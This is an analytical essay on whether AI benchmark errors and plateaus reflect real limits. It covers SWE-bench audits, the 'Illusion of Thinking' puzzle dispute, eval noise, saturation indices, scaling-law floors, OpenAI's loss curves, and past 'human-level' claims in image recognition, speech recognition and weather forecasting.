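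Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an article accepted by the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. The trail would include the audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks.

The second score would have been useful during the plateau on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%, so it failed 100 tasks. If the 31 almost impossible tasks it solved were among the 82 that OpenAI found to be flawed, it failed 51 flawed tasks and 49 others, and scored 88.3% on the 418 tasks without a known flaw. Some of those 49 failed tasks may also be flawed, since OpenAI audited only the tasks that o3 had trouble with. But nobody had shown them to be broken, so a better model still had plenty of room to improve on GPT-5.2's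 score.

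## Experiments that change one part of an evaluation at a time

Audits depend on a reviewer's judgment of each question. Experimenters can avoid some of that judgment by giving the same model the same questions, changing one part of the setup and comparing the scores. If the error falls, the amount removed wasn't irreducible. For example, the choice of text-extraction program seems to account for more than half of one model's error on RVL-CDIP, the scanned-document test.

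If the error stays the same, the experiment rules out only the changed part as the cause, and only over the range tested. For example, if a task needs 100,000 tokens (the words or pieces of words that models read and write), a model will still fail when its limit is doubled from 10,000 to 20,000.

### The harness and the grader

In February 2026 Epoch AI rebuilt the harness it uses to run SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and tested key models again. It changed the tools and the loop around the model, the environments in which the code runs, and the token limits. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores improved significantly, but gives no before and after figures. The models hadn't changed, so some of their earlier errors were measurement artifacts. Because Epoch AI changed several parts at once, the result doesn't show which ones had caused the errors. Token limits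 are probably no longer a cause, since models reach the new ones only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop.

Developers also leave out tasks that don't run reliably on their machines. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. If a model solved all of Epoch AI's 484 tasks and would have failed the other 16, leaving them out would raise its score by 3.2 points. The real effect is much smaller, because models in another harness had solved 11 of the 16 at least once. But even a one-point effect would be larger than the differences among the seven models that scored between 80.0% and 80.9%. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety avoids such differences by running every model with the same simple command-line tool. This makes the comparison fairer, but a model might score higher with tools designed for it.

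An experimenter can also keep the models' answers and change the grader. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation organization METR had four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches and decide whether they would accept them. As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes a score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points below those from the automatic tests. Part of this gap comes from a stricter standard, because the maintainers could also reject a patch for poor code quality, which the tests don't measure.

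### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, stop solving puzzles past a certain size. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

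The models had 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens, and a program checked every move. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then dropped to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi this drop happened at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. On River Crossing it mostly happened at three pairs, which take only 11. Near the drop, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, argued that the results made it very unlikely that such models would reach human-level general intelligence, but acknowledged that many people also fail with eight disks.

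Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the experiment:

- A move takes about ten tokens to write, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000. No model could have written out the moves for 13 disks within the limit.
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, as it did in the experiment. The models got zero for not solving impossible puzzles.
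- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for a proper statistical test.

The first two objections are right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But the token limit doesn't explain failures with eight disks, whose solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the models made illegal moves early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, which doesn't fit Lawsen's suggestion that models cut long answers short before they reach the limit. Asking for a program, as in the third objection, changes the task along with the answer format. The program is short and well known, so writing it shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can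 carry out hundreds of moves without a mistake.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the length of the answers explained the model's failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, so that no answer was long. It still failed consistently on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with about eight or more disks. They also reran River Crossing with only solvable puzzles, and the model reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, which have very few solutions.

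Part of the original claim therefore survived. Reasoning models of mid-2025 made mistakes in long sequences of moves, well within their output limits, even when they had the method. The evidence for a fundamental barrier is much weaker, because a sharp drop can come from small errors that add up. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
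|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

If the first mistake typically comes around move 40 and the error rate is constant, the rate is about one in 40, and the model should solve only 46% of five-disk puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them, so its error rate per move must rise with the size of the puzzle. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes that small errors in attention, the mechanism language models use to pick out the relevant parts of earlier text, accumulate as the text gets longer, until the model writes a wrong token. The paper's formula has two adjustable numbers and fits the accuracy of three models on most of eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, though it failed completely in one case. A good fit doesn't prove that attention is the cause, but it shows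 that the drop in accuracy doesn't require a separate "collapse" of reasoning.

If the errors are occasional slips, correcting them one by one should get a system past the supposed barrier. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that has separate model calls vote on each move. It completed a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves without a mistake. The models' failures on the puzzle were therefore reducible, as the theory of limits would predict when a puzzle's rules determine its solution.

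Later models do better on their own, but the results are mixed. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved logical formulas up to the sixth level of difficulty, while most of the others failed from the third level on. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. But Utsho and colleagues didn't raise the token limit for harder puzzles and counted unfinished answers as collapses, so some of the collapses may come from the limit, the problem Lawsen had pointed out a year earlier.

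Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models without tools on 360 new planning tasks, including block-stacking puzzles with up to 477 blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234 with half an hour per task. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps.

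Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every meaningful name in the tasks with random letters, which leaves the logic the same. GPT-5 solved 53 fewer tasks and DeepSeek-R1 solved 64 fewer, so the difficulty of the planning can't explain those extra failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. It recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle from their structure alone, which may have helped it, but on the other four kinds it solved only seven fewer tasks in total.

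### Repeated runs, prompts and judges

A language model often gives different answers to the same question, so a small change in the score may be due to chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation between runs on the same questions from the variation caused by the choice of questions.

Suppose a model taking a 100-question test always gets 60 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets each of the remaining 20 right half the time, so its average score is 70%. Let p be the chance of a right answer on a given question. The variance between runs is the average of p(1 − p), which is 0.05 per question. The variance between questions is the variance of p, which is 0.16. Dividing each variance by 100 and taking the square root gives the standard error of the score from that source. Averaging several runs divides the variance between runs by the number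 of runs.

| Runs averaged | Standard error from runs | Standard error from questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 4.0 points | 4.6 points |
| 5 | 1.0 points | 4.0 points | 4.1 points |
| 25 | 0.4 points | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |

More runs make the score on these 100 questions very precise, but only more questions can show how the model would do on similar ones. Repeated runs also show which errors persist. In the example, 20 points of the 30% error come from questions that the model never gets right. The other 10 points come from questions that it sometimes gets right, so those errors are unlikely to be part of an error floor unless the model is guessing among a few options.

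Changing the harness but keeping the same questions makes smaller differences detectable, because much of the variation between questions cancels out. In Wang's example, two models each solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. With one run each and without matching questions, their scores must differ by about 12 points to rule out luck. Comparing them question by question lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. These thresholds may be too low for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated runs often vary more than the standard formula predicts, especially for agents.

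The prompt and the judge (a model that grades other models' answers) also affect scores. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges classify 141 answers as safe or unsafe. Each judge was run with five prompt wordings and three settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and each combination was repeated eight times. Disagreement between judges about particular answers made up 44% of the variance, while prompt wording and temperature contributed less than 5% each. Error margins meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 80% of the time when they ignored the choice of judge and prompt.

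In another of Messing's experiments, judges classified 50 answers that nine people had also classified. Agreement with the human majority ranged from 66% to 84%, depending on the judge, prompt and temperature. A test that used only one of these combinations could therefore suggest an error floor anywhere from 16% to 34% for the same answers and key. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80% agreement.

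A judge that favours whichever answer comes first does so in every run. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* uses this kind of bias as an example of what an analysis of variation misses. Showing the judge the same two answers in the opposite order would reveal the bias.

Trying many setups and reporting only the best also makes the error look more reducible than it is. In the 100-question example, if someone tries ten prompts that make no real difference, the best will score about 3.4 points above the true average. Messing cites evidence that Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and published only the highest score. Rerunning the winning setup would remove this advantage.

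### Training on deliberately corrupted labels

The same method shows whether wrong training labels limit a model's accuracy. Experimenters corrupt a known share of the training labels, train a model on them and test it against correct labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, about 11% of all the labels are correct. The model still classified more than 90% of the test digits correctly.

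Of every 101 labels on pictures of a three, about 11 are "three", and each of the other digits appears about 10 times. The right label is only slightly more common than any other, but Angluin and Laird's result on noisy examples suggests that a model can learn the difference with enough data. Even a perfect model would score only about 11% against an answer key as noisy as the training labels.

Random label errors are easier to overcome than errors that follow a pattern, which models can learn to copy, as they did on RVL-CDIP. Labels from a weaker model contain patterned errors, so they are a more realistic test. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) found that strong models trained on such labels consistently did better than the weaker model that produced them.

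### Faults that hide each other and changes that leak answers

Changing one part at a time can miss faults that act together. Suppose a model fails 100 of 500 coding tasks. On 60 of these, the token limit is too low and the tests also require a function name that the task description doesn't mention. The other 40 are too hard for the model. Raising only the limit changes nothing because the tests still reject the model's code, and adding only the name to the description changes nothing because the model still runs out of tokens. Someone who tried each change separately would put the error floor at 20%, but making both changes lowers the error to 8%. Testing every combination, as Messing did with judges, prompts and temperatures, can find such faults, but ten on-or-off changes make 1,024 combinations.

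A fault can also affect only some models. OpenAI found that models that had seen SWE-bench tasks in training were more likely to pass tests with unstated requirements. Adding those requirements to the task descriptions would therefore help a model that hadn't seen the tasks much more than one that had. A small gain for a model that had seen them wouldn't show that the original descriptions were adequate.

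Finally, a change may lower the error by giving the model access to the answer. The fixes for SWE-bench tasks are public and also appear in each project's later version history, so Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the history after the date of the issue. If a harness skipped either step, models could score higher by looking up the fix. An improvement is much better evidence against the old harness if it remains when the model can't reach the answers.

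## Inferring a limit from a plateau or a fitted curve

When the best scores stop rising, or a curve fitted to them levels off below a perfect score, the pattern alone doesn't show what caused it. Yet many claims that models have reached a limit, and that the remaining error is irreducible, rest only on such patterns.

### When a benchmark stops separating the best models

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest observed. If the scores are statistically indistinguishable but not near the highest observed, they call the benchmark stagnated. Stagnation may come from weaknesses the models share, noise, or faults in the test, and a later model may end it. Saturation on a sound test can mean that models have mastered the task.

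Their saturation index uses the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of test items n:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n].

R compares the gap between the two scores with the gap that chance might produce. The index is 1 if the scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Akhtar and colleagues describe an index of at least 0.7 as high and at least 0.9 as very high.

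Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 500-item test and the fifth-best scores 89.5%. Multiplying each score by its error rate gives 0.090 and 0.094, which add up to 0.184. Dividing that sum by √500 (22.4) and taking the square root gives 0.091. R is the 0.005 gap between the scores divided by 0.091, or 0.055. The index is then 0.997, so the benchmark counts as very highly saturated.

The usual formula for chance variation divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n because a few of their benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items, which would make the margin of error tiny and the index very low. The effect is to treat a test of 500 items as if it had only 22. With the best score still at 90%, the choice matters a lot:

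| Fifth-best score | Index, dividing by √500 | Index, dividing by 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 89.5% | 0.997 | 0.93 |
| 85% | 0.77 | 0.003 |
| 80% | 0.41 | below 0.001 |

A gap of five points on 500 items is 2.4 ordinary standard errors, which most statisticians would accept as a real difference, but the default index still classifies that benchmark as highly saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks. They took 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that model developers released between January 2022 and November 2025, kept those that appeared in at least five reports, and added widely cited benchmarks and some that filled gaps. The index was high or very high for 29 of the 60, including 14 where it was very high. Switching to the usual n left only 18% of the benchmarks in the same category but changed their ranking little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The ranking is therefore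 more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

Older benchmarks had somewhat higher indices. Of those released in the past 24 months, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than 60 months old, but this trend wasn't statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets had lower indices, though this is partly an effect of the formula, since the same scores on a test 16 times as large give an R twice as high. Private test sets didn't seem to prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Forty benchmarks had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or contamination, and these were more often saturated. They were also about 20 months older on average, so the data can't show whether the quality problems caused the plateaus.

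The index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation because Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. Five models tied at 40% get an index of 1, as do five tied at 99%. The authors warn that a cluster of low scores doesn't mean the task is solved, and that new kinds of models can spread the scores out again. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, five models scoring between 80.0% and 80.9% give an index above 0.99, but later models scored up to 95.5%, so the plateau was not a limit.

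### Writing tests that level off early

Majumdar uses the same index to look for evidence of his reliability ceiling, the limit that missing information places on any model. He compared benchmarks for code, mathematics and question answering with seven writing benchmarks he collected, including WritingBench and POEMetric. The saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, but most had top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar takes this as a sign of "unresolvable context", meaning matters of taste that no input could settle. In his theory, such context produces a permanent gap.

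Taste probably explains some of the contrast between mathematics and writing, but an early plateau on a writing test has several other possible causes.

One is that the index doesn't suit these scores. Its formula for chance variation is for tests where each answer is right or wrong, and Akhtar and colleagues note that tests scored by judges need a different one. Suppose a judge rates 400 stories per model, and the best model averages 8.0 out of 10 and the fifth-best 7.5. The formula assumes that scores for individual stories vary by about four points, which gives an index of 0.87. If they really vary by one point, the index is 0.08, which would mean the test still separates the models well.

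The judge may also be noisy or rarely give full marks. Noise can only lower a perfect story's score, so if a judge mistakenly takes one point out of 10 off every second perfect story, a perfect writer averages 95%. A judge that never gives more than 9 out of 10 limits every writer to 90%. Having the same judge score admired human stories, without knowing who wrote them, would help detect these problems. If those stories also stop at 90%, the scale is a likely cause. If they score well above the models, the models haven't reached a limit.

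Another possibility is that the models are alike. Developers train their models on much of the same public text and then tune them towards similar preferences, so the models may write similar stories and get similar scores. If so, a model trained differently could do better.

The ceiling in Majumdar's theorem concerns how well a model can reproduce one particular correct output, which the tests don't require. Many different stories could earn full marks from a judge, just as many different programs can pass the same tests, so uncertainty about which story a person would have written doesn't limit the score. Taste would limit the score if readers disagreed about the same story and the model didn't know who was reading. Having several readers score every story would show how much of the lost score depends on the reader.

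### The irreducible term in scaling laws

In pretraining, language models learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers measure their progress by log-loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next. It falls smoothly as models and datasets grow, and a common formula for this is

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

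where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, a, b and E come from fitting the formula to the losses of many training runs. The term with N is the loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss from its limited data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, which leaves E. Researchers therefore call E the irreducible loss.

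In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted this formula to the training runs behind their model Chinchilla and put E at 1.69. In 2024 Epoch AI reconstructed the data from the published graphs, fitted the formula again and got 1.82. For Chinchilla itself, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the two fits work out as follows:

| Fit | E | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total |
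|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| 2024 | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

The fits nearly agree on the total, which researchers can measure, but the part of it that a better model could remove is 0.25 in the 2022 fit and 0.16 in the 2024 fit.

This problem doesn't go away with more careful fitting. Consider two simpler curves, where x is the amount of computing power relative to the smallest run:

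| x | 2.0 + x^−0.3 | 1.8 + 1.2x^−0.233 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 3 | 2.719 | 2.729 |
| 10 | 2.501 | 2.502 |
| 100 | 2.251 | 2.210 |
| 1,000 | 2.126 | 2.040 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.016 | 1.848 |
| Floor | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Between x = 1 and x = 10 the curves never differ by more than 0.01, so a little scatter in the measurements would make them indistinguishable, even though their floors differ by 0.2. A researcher whose largest run is at x = 10 has a loss of 2.50 and can't tell whether 0.5 or 0.7 of it is avoidable. A higher floor with a faster decline looks almost the same as a lower floor with a slower decline until the runs get much larger, and even at 100 times the smallest run the curves differ by just 0.04.

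Even an accurate value of E might not be the true randomness of the text. The log-loss is the sum of the uncertainty that remains about the next token given the preceding text and a penalty for the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Majumdar derives a scaling law in which the penalty shrinks to zero as the model and its data grow, so that E is exactly the remaining uncertainty. The derivation assumes that a large enough model of the given kind can learn every pattern in the text. If it can't, E also includes the penalty for the patterns it misses, just as a straight-line model of the sprouting seeds kept an error of 36.7% however much data it had.

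E is also specific to one training method, one test text and one tokenizer. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with every combination of the model designs and public text collections typical of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Models from different years therefore lie on different curves. A single curve through a company's past models mixes these improvements with the effect of scale, so its floor doesn't limit the next method.

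### How predictable English is

In 1951, Claude Shannon tried to measure how much uncertainty remains about the next letter of an English text when the preceding letters are known. A person read a passage and guessed the next letter until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. His alphabet had 26 letters and a space, so each character would carry 4.75 bits if all 27 were equally likely at every position. After reading 100 letters, the person got the next one right on the first guess 80% of the time, and Shannon estimated that English has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

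The estimate is a range because the number of guesses doesn't determine the probabilities. Suppose a reader gets 80% of the letters on the first guess and the rest on the second. That could happen if every letter is an 80–20 choice between two options (0.72 bits per letter), or if 60% of the letters are certain and the other 40% are an even choice between two (0.40 bits per letter).

Shannon's lower figure also depends on the guesser being ideal, always trying the most likely letter first. Real people miss patterns, and their extra guesses raise the figure. So a better predictor could in principle go below 0.6.

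Later estimates with people were near the top of Shannon's range. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter instead of guessing it, so that their bets would reveal their probabilities, and got about 1.3 bits. An online guessing experiment in 2019 gave about 1.22. In 1992, researchers at IBM used a statistical language model and got 1.75 bits on a larger set of characters.

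Chinchilla reached about 0.67 bits per byte on a collection of web pages in 2022, and a byte of English text is nearly always one character. Its figure is about half of what people achieved in Shannon's experiment, although the comparison is rough, since web pages contain a lot of repetitive text and Shannon left out punctuation and capital letters. Newer models have presumably gone lower, but their developers rarely publish such figures. Chinchilla's fitted floor of 1.69 nats per token comes to about 0.6 bits per character, at roughly four characters per token. This matches Shannon's lower figure, but the match isn't good evidence of a limit, because neither number is a reliable floor.

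No predictor can beat the true probabilities on average, so any predictor's loss on fresh text is an upper limit on the text's true uncertainty, apart from sampling error. Results like these can therefore lower the estimate of the floor, but they can't show how low the true floor is.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of code from its codebase that it had kept out of training.

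Reversing the logarithm turns the loss back into a typical probability (a geometric average) for the right token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists these losses:

| Model | Log-loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
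| Range in which OpenAI expects further major advances | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The decline was very uneven. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

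The plateau in loss across models up to GPT-5.2 was not a limit, unless something is wrong with the measurements. Someone who had seen only those models could easily have concluded that the loss was close to its floor. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.80 would have taken five years at the earlier rate, but takes less than nine months at the later one. People disagree about what caused the plateau.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, attributes it to OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining for two years. The change of pace coincides with a model nicknamed Spud, from around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems with large training runs, applied the improvements it had saved up and then used computing power that had been waiting. gw doesn't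 claim that this is certainly true, but considers it the default explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

GPT-4.5 is good evidence that the lowest achievable loss was below the plateau. OpenAI released this unusually large model in early 2025, during the slow stretch, and Mowshowitz notes that its loss was similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. A company willing to train a bigger model could already reach a lower loss.

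Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, adds that most of the attention in 2025 and 2026 went to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, and to the software around models. He would like to see the same graph with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. The choice of axis matters because scaling laws relate loss to model size and data, not to dates. If a company trains models of the same size on the same amount of data for three years, its loss will stay flat however far it is from the floor.

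The slow stretch could also be partly a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about this, and that OpenAI acknowledges its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artifact explains the shape of the curve, but mentions the worry that OpenAI changed its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. Suppose a piece of code has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 900 under the new one. If GPT-4's average loss is 0.91 per token, its total loss on the code is 910. A newer model with a total loss of 819 would be 10% better, but its loss per token would still be 0.91 (819/900). Publishing the loss per byte of code would remove this doubt, because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

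A plateau in pretraining loss doesn't imply that models have stopped improving at the tasks people give them, either. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only after they get better at understanding and monitoring their models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using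 it to set limits. The levels of the two companies' curves are comparable only if both use the same test text and tokenizer.

Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's test code. If the test set is clean, a loss of 0.76 means the floor is at most about 0.76. The recent acceleration is no better a guide to where the decline will end than the plateau was. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would reach zero around 2031, which would require a model to predict every token of OpenAI's code with certainty, including names that programmers choose arbitrarily.

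## Claimed limits and what became of them

Some of the limits in earlier sections didn't last. Models passed the 83.6% ceiling that OpenAI's audit implied for SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly again after a long plateau. Four older claims, about images, speech, weather and people's lives, show what happens to such limits over a longer period.

### Image recognition

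In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories per photograph and was wrong only if the official label wasn't among them. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014, when GoogLeNet won. The organisers then measured how well people do the same task, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports a human error rate of 5.1%.

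The 5.1% figure came from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute. A second person practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. The organisers presented the 5.1% as a comparison, not a limit, but it became the standard for "human-level" image recognition. Practitioners often use human error as a stand-in for the Bayes error.

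Models passed the human figure within months. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reports what its authors believed was the first published result to beat it, but warns that this doesn't make machine vision better than human vision in general. A recent textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), instead credits ResNet, which won the contest later that year with an error of 3.57%. The 2017 winner had an error of 2.25% on the same test, so the improvement came from the models.

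The organisers' own data already showed that 5.1% was a poor estimate of the Bayes error. The annotator mislabelled 76 images, and GoogLeNet got 46 of those right. Apart from lucky guesses, the information needed to label those 46 must have been in the pictures. In 28 of the 76 errors, the annotator confused similar categories, such as the more than 120 breeds of dog in the test. In others, the annotator didn't know the right category was on the list. Both kinds of error come from gaps in a person's knowledge, which a model can fill by training on more pictures.

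The two people also mostly missed different images. Of the 204 images that both labelled, they both got only five (2.4%) wrong, and the organisers considered two of those five mislabelled. Nobody could score 2.4% this way, because it would require always choosing the better of two answers while knowing the correct label. But the small overlap shows that most of the first annotator's errors were peculiar to that person. The 5.1% also came from a sample small enough to make it uncertain by about 1.1 percentage points in either direction.

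The Bayes error for ImageNet is still unknown, partly because the labels are worse than the organisers thought. They found wrong labels on about five of the 1,500 images (0.3%), but they looked among the images that the annotator or GoogLeNet had misclassified. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the contest's validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images contained objects from more than one category. With the new labels, accuracy rose by at most 1.2% for models trained on ImageNet and by 5 to 6% for general-purpose models that read both text and images. One likely reason is that the ImageNet models had learned the dataset's labelling habits.

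### Conversational speech

Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. Switchboard is a standard test made of telephone conversations between strangers about an assigned topic. Older literature put the human error rate on Switchboard near 4%.

Microsoft measured human error on Switchboard again in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo et al., 2016). Professional transcribers had an error rate of 5.9%, and Microsoft's system had 5.8%. On CallHome, a harder test made of calls between friends and family, the transcribers had 11.3% and the system 11.0%. Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity.

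IBM doubted the existing figures for human error and hired its own transcribers, whose error rate on Switchboard was 5.1%. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) concludes that human parity was attainable on Switchboard but "not achieved yet", and that on CallHome it was "a distant dream". IBM's and Microsoft's figures for human error on Switchboard differ by 0.8 points, eight times the margin by which Microsoft's system had beaten its transcribers.

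Much of the difference probably comes from procedure. A transcriber who replays unclear phrases and passes the result to a second listener will make fewer errors than someone who types everything once. Switchboard has no single human error rate, so a claim of human parity has no fixed meaning unless it includes how the transcribers worked.

The reference transcripts are also made by people and contain mistakes. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) found that people and Microsoft's system mostly made the same kinds of common errors. The main exception was that the system confused "uh", which marks a hesitation, with "uh-huh", which signals agreement. When people and machines make the same errors, the speech may be unclear or the reference may be wrong.

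*Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) corrected the reference transcripts and changed the official scoring rules. Commercial systems then had error rates below 5%, and the best research system had an error rate of 2.3%. On a measure that doesn't penalise missing words, the research system was clearly more accurate than a commercial human transcription service. The 2.3% isn't comparable with IBM's 5.1% estimate of human error, which would also fall with a better reference. Both the models and the measurement had changed, but some of the error that once looked like a limit of human hearing came from mistakes in the reference transcripts.

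### Weather beyond two weeks

Meteorologists have long held that nobody can forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this limit to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, though people usually credit it to Edward Lorenz, a pioneer of chaos theory. Errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolating from this gave a limit of about two weeks. Lorenz provided the theory in 1969, with a simplified model in which small-scale errors spread quickly to larger scales.

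Chaos alone doesn't put a fixed limit on prediction. If errors always double at the same rate, each halving of the error in the starting conditions extends the forecast by the same number of days, so it can be extended indefinitely. In Lorenz's 1969 model, smaller errors grow faster, so each halving extends the forecast by less than the one before. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, describes the result as a fixed time horizon for prediction, however small the initial uncertainty.

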